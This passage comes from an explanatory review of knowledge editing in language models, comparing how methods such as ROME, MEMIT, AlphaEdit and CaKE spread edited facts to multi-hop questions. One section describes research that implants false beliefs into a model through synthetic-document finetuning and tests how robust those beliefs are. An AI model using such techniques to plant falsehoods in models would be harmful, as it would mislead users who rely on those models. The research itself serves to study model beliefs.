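This inference is plausible because suppression would help explain failures of both kinds of edit. In the Picasso question, the signal for Hartford is weak or missing, so the model can still answer Madrid. After a first-hop edit, the signal is present but may be too strong. He et al. give the example of an edit that makes the Eiffel Tower the tallest building in the world. When asked which country the tallest building is in, the edited model should answer France but may just answer "Eiffel Tower".

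With ROME at layer 5, removing the new first-hop answer from the model's options raised the number of correct answers from 85 to 121. The unedited model gave 121 correct answers on the original facts, or 125 with the same removal. Many first-hop failures therefore seem to occur because the new object crowds out an answer the model had already found. Copying the edit into six layers made the problem worse, with 23 correct answers before the removal and 52 after.

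He and colleagues also found that after an edit, the original answer was still among the ten most likely tokens in 46% of cases. This is weaker evidence that the old fact survives, since a city like Madrid might be among the most likely answers to a question about a capital anyway.

The depth and suppression explanations are compatible. Depth explains why the edit's signal is missing when the model looks up Spain's capital in a later layer, and suppression explains why the model can still retrieve Madrid. Both conflict with the idea that ROME replaces the old fact.

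### Reversed relations

The simplest failure requires neither explanation. If an edit makes Nicholas Carminowe a sibling of Prince, it has little effect on the model's answer to a question about Carminowe's siblings, because ROME stores the change under Prince's key.

Even applying the edit much more strongly would not help, because the edit's new value was chosen to make the words "Nicholas Carminowe" more likely. In a question about Carminowe, it would favour Carminowe's own name over Prince's. Copying the edit into more layers has the same problem.

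The model has a better chance with other logical consequences. Cohen and colleagues include transitive relations under logical generalization. For example, if an edit moves a building to Glasgow, the building is now in Scotland. Both facts have the same subject, so the question sends the edited key through the matrix. The model still has to infer Scotland from Glasgow, but the change is available to it.

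### Similar gradients

A more general way to predict which facts will change is to check whether they depend on the same weights as the edited fact. In *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured this overlap with gradients. The gradient of an answer's probability shows how much a small change in each weight would raise or lower that probability. They computed this gradient for the original fact and for a related fact, then took the cosine similarity between the two.

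When ROME and MEMIT edited GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B on RippleEdits, related facts changed more successfully if their gradients were more similar to the edited fact's, with a correlation of up to 0.85. The correlation was not significant for facts that should have stayed the same.

This fits the role of keys in ROME. For a single matrix and a single token, the gradient is a column vector times the key written as a row. The cosine similarity of two such gradients is therefore the cosine similarity of their keys multiplied by that of their column vectors. If two questions produce very different keys at the matrix, their gradients there will be dissimilar, and an edit made for one will do little to change the answer to the other.

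However, an edit can also spread through shared weights to statements that don't logically follow from it. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, the models also completed "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria". The gradients for the plain and negated sentences were very similar, so the edit changed both. The models also tended to answer "Syria" when asked which language DiCaprio speaks. The edited fact's gradient was closer to the gradient for this wrong answer than to the gradient for "Arabic".

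Qin and colleagues state that they have shown correlation, not causation. Their data also fall into two clusters, which they attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits, so some of the correlation may reflect whether the edit itself worked.

### Evidence that doesn't fit the depth explanation

The depth explanation assumes that a model works through a question one hop at a time, retrieving later facts in later layers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Layer-Order Inversion* that this order does not hold in longer chains. They used the same decoding method as Biran and colleagues on MQuAKE questions that the unedited models answered correctly. On four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, they could decode the final answer at the end of the question from layer 4.2 on average, but could not decode the first bridge entity at the subject's name until layer 5.6.

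Liu and colleagues suggest that the wording of the whole question can make some answers likely before the model has worked out the steps. Such a shortcut would also bypass an edit. If "Picasso" and "capital" together already favour Madrid, the model may never need to look up the capital of Spain. Reading an entity from a hidden state does not prove that the model uses it, but in GPT-J, disrupting early layers at the last tokens of the question affected the answer more than disrupting them at the subject.

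They found no inversion in two-hop questions, so their results don't contradict the experiments on questions like the Picasso one. But the results make it risky to apply the same explanation to the three-hop and four-hop questions in MQuAKE.

The RippleEdits results are a more direct problem for the depth explanation, which predicts a wide gap between first-hop and second-hop edits. In GPT-2, ROME and MEMIT did about equally well on both. The benchmark's lenient scoring may have helped the second-hop edits, because the right answer to their test questions is the new object, which an edited model tends to give too often.

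Some of the scores may also be based on few second-hop questions. When Shi filtered the benchmark's popular edits for three newer models, only 25 to 40 second-hop tests remained for each, compared with 572 to 644 first-hop tests. Neither point clearly explains the whole discrepancy, and GPT-2 may also divide the two hops between its layers differently from GPT-J.

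## Surface association or changed belief: comparisons with other ways of supplying a fact

Edited models repeat the new fact but often fail on questions that depend on it, especially when the edited fact comes second in a chain. Zhong and colleagues conclude from this that editing methods are "hard coding" facts into the model instead of integrating them as new knowledge. Cohen and colleagues similarly conclude that most changes are "surface-level" and don't reach related facts.

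Neither paper sets the argument out in steps, but it seems to be this:

1. After an edit, the model gives the new object when asked for the edited fact.
2. It usually fails to give the answers that follow from that fact.
3. A model that had really learned the fact would usually give those answers.
4. So the edit has changed which words follow a name and has left the model's knowledge as it was.

The third step is the easiest to dispute, because a model may fail because it is bad at combining facts. One way to check is to give the same model the same fact in a different way. If it can then answer the questions, the edit caused the failure.

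### The new fact in the prompt

In-context editing states the new fact in the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. Cohen and colleagues put a sentence beginning "Imagine that" before each RippleEdits query. Averaged over the benchmark, this method scored 29 points higher than ROME on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA and more than 10 points higher on GPT-NeoX. On logical generalization after popular edits, LLaMA scored 57.2% with the prompt and 22.0% with ROME. But on first-hop questions about recent edits, GPT-NeoX scored 29.0% with the prompt and 54.3% with ROME.

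LLaMA could therefore work out many of these consequences, but ROME had not supplied the fact in a form the model could use. Stating the fact in the prompt may work better because attention can access the sentence at every layer, so the fact is still available when the model reaches the second hop. The sentence also contains both names, which helps with reversed relations.

But a good score here is weak evidence that knowledge has changed. A person asked to imagine that London is the capital of France can answer questions about that world and still think the capital is Paris.

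MeLLo, a system that Zhong and colleagues built, also leaves the weights alone and keeps the edits in an external list. Given the question about the British prime minister's spouse, the model first writes a subquestion, "Who is the British prime minister?", and answers "Boris Johnson" from its own weights. A separate retrieval model then finds the stored edit closest to the subquestion, in this case that Rishi Sunak is the head of government. The model checks whether the edit contradicts its answer. Here it does, so the model changes the answer to Sunak and writes the next subquestion, about Sunak's spouse. If the closest edit is irrelevant to a subquestion, the model keeps its own answer.

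When the list held the edits for one question, GPT-J using MeLLo answered 38.9% of the MQuAKE-CF questions correctly, compared with 11.8% for MEMIT with chain of thought and 39.5% for the unedited model.

MeLLo did even better on the real updates in MQuAKE-T, scoring 85.9%, while the unedited model using chain of thought scored 46.8%. A method that only supplied the new fact should not beat that baseline by so much. The loop evidently also helps with the reasoning, so the comparison with MEMIT doesn't isolate the effect of where the fact is stored. MeLLo also gets worse as the list of edits grows. With the edits for 3,000 questions, it scored 14.2% on MQuAKE-CF and MEMIT scored 5.4%.

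### Training on varied uses of a fact

CaKE, a method that Yao and colleagues propose, is evidence that changing a model's weights can work as well as these two methods. For each edit, a language model writes several plain statements of the fact and a few small puzzles that use it. Suppose the edit makes someone a citizen of Japan. In one puzzle, this person wears green, two others wear red and blue, and the question is what citizenship the person in green holds. In another, a book mentions Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and the question is which page mentions this person's country. The edited fact is the second hop in the clothing puzzle and the first hop in the book puzzle.

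CaKE then finetunes the model on this material with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and keeps the original weights fixed. The table gives percent accuracy on the corrected MQuAKE-CF subset. "Bare fact" means finetuning on the new fact alone, with a variant of LoRA.

| Method | Llama 3 8B, single-hop | Llama 3 8B, multi-hop | Qwen2.5 7B, single-hop | Qwen2.5 7B, multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
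| Unedited | 78.4 | 28.6 | 72.8 | 39.5 |
| ROME | 86.4 | 15.5 | 73.4 | 8.8 |
| MeLLo | 19.5 | 16.0 | 34.5 | 7.6 |
| Bare fact | 64.7 | 24.6 | 36.5 | 25.9 |
| CaKE | 90.1 | 57.1 | 90.3 | 63.1 |

Models edited with CaKE correctly answer several times as many multi-hop questions as models edited with ROME, and their general test scores change little. So storing a new fact in the weights doesn't by itself cause the multi-hop failures. Even finetuning on the bare fact produced more correct multi-hop answers than ROME on both models, although it was much less reliable on single-hop questions.

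The puzzles use invented details such as clothes and page numbers, so they don't reveal the test answers, but they do give the model practice at two-step questions. This practice may be why CaKE's scores are so far above the unedited models' scores, so some of the gain is probably unrelated to the edited facts.

MeLLo performed far worse here than it did originally. It also got most single-hop questions wrong, so the procedure itself seems to have failed on these models. Zhong and colleagues noted that it works best with models that follow its instructions easily.

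### Negated sentences and true-or-false questions

If an edit only ties a word to a name, the model should also produce that word in sentences where it is wrong. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, tested this on nine locate-then-edit methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit but not ROME. In one example, they edited a model to change Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, then checked whether it completed "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English".

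Edited models often gave the new object even after a negated prompt. On edits from CounterFact, Llama 3 8B edited with MEMIT gave the new object in 98.2% of cases after the plain prompt and in 69.4% after the negated one. With AlphaEdit, the figures were 95.6% and 73.1%. Liu and colleagues also made the edits with negated sentences, such as one saying that a person's mother tongue is not English. After these edits with MEMIT, the model still gave the negated object ("English" in this example) for 81.5% of the plain prompts.

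This is unsurprising, because the model computes the subject's key before it reaches "is" or "is not". The edit therefore makes the same change in both sentences, and only later processing can distinguish them.

Liu and colleagues overstate their result when they write that all nine methods collapse on all four datasets. On one dataset, Wiki-Counterfact, MEMIT gave the new object after only 6.2% of negated prompts, compared with 77.5% of plain ones. The main results also lack a comparison with unedited facts. If an unedited model tends to continue "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French", the edited fact is behaving much like an ordinary one.

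Their other test asks the model to judge whether a statement of the new fact is true or false, so the word "English" would not answer the question. Qwen2.5 7B edited with MEMIT gave the new object for 93.4% of the CounterFact prompts but judged only 37.3% of the corresponding statements true. With AlphaEdit, the figures were 86.0% and 31.2%.

Guessing would give about 50%, so the edited models mostly rejected statements they would have produced themselves when completing a prompt. This fits the evidence that the old fact survives an edit, although a general tendency to answer "false" would also lower the scores. The models had received 2,000 edits, in batches of 100, so accumulated damage may have contributed too.

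### Tests of belief depth

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) propose a broader standard, belief depth, which is the degree to which an implanted fact behaves like one learned in ordinary training. They measure it in three ways.

- **Generality.** The model does tasks to which the fact is only indirectly relevant. After an edit that raises the usual temperature for baking cakes from 350°F to 450°F, it might write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget.
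- **Robustness.** The researchers tell the model that its training included something false and ask it to answer from first principles. In other tests they ask it to find the error in a text that assumes the fact, or have a second model argue against the fact over four turns.
- **Internal representation.** A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's hidden states for true and false statements, shows whether the implanted statement looks like a true one.

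Slocum and colleagues used these tests to compare three ways of implanting 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B. The first was a system prompt, the best of 20 that another model had written to be as convincing as possible. The second was AlphaEdit, and the third was synthetic document finetuning, which trained the model on 40,000 generated documents that treat the fact as true, such as news articles and textbook passages. They mixed in the same number of ordinary web pages to stop the model from bringing up the fact in unrelated conversations.

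AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. It often implanted one aspect of a fact but not a coherent whole that the model used in other tasks. When the system prompt supplied the fact, the model applied it widely, even in estimates several steps removed from it, but often gave it up when challenged. After synthetic document finetuning, the model usually applied the fact widely and kept it when challenged.

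It failed mainly on facts that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to treat gravity as an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that asserted it.

The prompting result matters most for the argument about ripple effects because it shows that a model given a fact in its prompt can pass tests of that fact's consequences and still revert to its original belief. Passing these tests therefore doesn't establish that an edit has changed the model's belief, although failing them is evidence that the edit is shallow.

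The simple version of the probe has the same weakness, because it classified most prompted facts as true. Slocum and colleagues then trained a stricter probe on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. It could still identify most of the facts implanted by finetuning, but it missed the most plausible ones, which were all the events set after the model's training data ended and three of the five set before.

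The comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit. Each fact was a description several paragraphs long, whereas AlphaEdit expects a subject, a relation and an object. Slocum and colleagues had to split each description into single-sentence claims and have a language model rewrite them in that form. If a claim was too short, such as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%", the edited model couldn't link it to the others. If it was long enough to stand alone, the extra words altered the key. Adding more rewrites of each claim didn't help. The study is therefore good evidence that AlphaEdit can't implant a detailed story, but weaker evidence about whether it can implant a single new fact, such as a change of prime minister.

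The methods also received very different amounts of material. The 40,000 documents contained about 20 million tokens, and the model usually adopted the implanted facts only after training on 1 to 5 million of them. But quantity alone doesn't explain the result. When Slocum and colleagues replaced the varied documents with the same number of paraphrases of the description, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse on the tests of generality. CaKE's results also suggest that a fact generalizes better when training shows it in use. ROME and MEMIT choose their new value with a single statement of the fact, so the procedure doesn't reward the model for using the fact elsewhere.

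### Unedited models also fail to combine facts

The third step of the argument is often false even for facts learned in ordinary training. Before editing, Llama 3 8B answered most of the single-hop questions but fewer than a third of the multi-hop ones. Yao and colleagues studied this model on two-hop questions for which it knew both facts. When it answered correctly, they could decode the bridge entity from its internal state at the last token of the question in 67.8% of cases. For facts that it didn't combine in any context they tried, the figure was 17.7%. These facts were about as isolated as an edited one, but few people would say that the model had merely hard-coded them.

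A fairer version of the third step would require edited facts to spread as well as ordinary facts do in the same model. ROME and MEMIT still fail that standard on MQuAKE overall, since their scores are well below the unedited baselines. But in Shi's tests of AlphaEdit, first-hop edits spread almost as well as ordinary facts, so the thesis fits second-hop edits much better than first-hop edits.

Chain of thought is a weaker objection. It recovers part of the loss, raising ROME's accuracy on MQuAKE-T from 0.3% to 11.3% and MEMIT's from 0.3% to 4.8%. So an edited model can sometimes use the new fact in reasoning that it writes out. But writing out the steps turns a multi-hop question into a series of nearly direct ones. Once the edited subject's name is in the text, its key passes through the edited layers, and a simple association between name and answer is enough for that step.

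### What a false fact should change

Some wrong answers may not be mistakes, because it is unclear what a false fact implies. In *THINKEVAL*, Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2025) give an example in which AlphaEdit changes Harry Potter's school in Llama 3 8B from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny. The edited model named Ilvermorny whenever it was asked directly, but it still tended to place Potter in Gryffindor and Gryffindor at Hogwarts, so a reader could infer the old school.

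Baser and colleagues measured this by multiplying the probabilities of the original answers along each such chain after the edit, then dividing by the same product from before the edit. The average ratio was 0.81 for two-step chains and 0.40 for five-step chains. They count a high ratio as a failure, since the old fact is still deducible. Yet the edit doesn't specify which house Potter now belongs to, and RippleEdits gives a model credit for leaving other facts about the subject unchanged unless the benchmark's rules mark them as dependent on the edit.

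In their paper on belief revision, Hase and colleagues add that an edit comes without a source, evidence or other context that would help a person interpret it. They also note that a language model learns from many authors who disagree, and may imitate different ones in different contexts. An edit doesn't specify whose beliefs should change. When an edit fails to spread, the cause could be the editing method, the model's limited ability to stay consistent, or its tendency to imitate its training text.

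Comparisons with other methods help separate these causes. The same LLaMA model did much better when the fact was in the prompt, and the same Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models did much better after CaKE, so the editing method must cause much of the failure. The long descriptions that Slocum and colleagues used also settle many questions about what else would be true. As for the missing source, they found that making the people and institutions in their documents more or less credible had little effect on how well the model took up the fact.

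Hase and colleagues avoided the problem of unclear consequences by training a language model from scratch on sentences about an artificial world. They set the dependencies between facts in that world, so that a person's place of study, for example, affects the probability of each occupation. They could then calculate what an ideal Bayesian reasoner would conclude from each edit. The edited model's probabilities still differed consistently from the correct ones, so ambiguous test questions don't fully explain poor generalization. The typical MQuAKE question, like the one about the prime minister's spouse, is also less ambiguous than the Harry Potter case.

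### Where the old fact is stored

ROME's failures also don't establish that facts are stored outside the middle MLP layers. In their study of causal tracing, Hase and colleagues found that ROME wrote new facts into GPT-J with an average score above 96% at every layer they tested except the last, including layers where tracing found little sign of the original fact. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact, but only some do. If so, an edit at one layer could override information stored at another.

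If this is right, an edit can succeed on the direct question without changing what is stored at the fact's original location. A failure on other questions would then show that the model can still retrieve the old fact in some other way, but not that tracing had misidentified where the fact was stored.

The same reasoning makes a successful edit poor evidence for localization. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing and strengthening facts, where knowing the location should help most. Across all their variants and editing methods, adding tracing results to the choice of layer explained at most 3.2 percentage points more of the variation in edit success. They only hypothesize that many layers could store a fact, and they note one reason to doubt it. Swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, so the layer at which information enters ought to matter.
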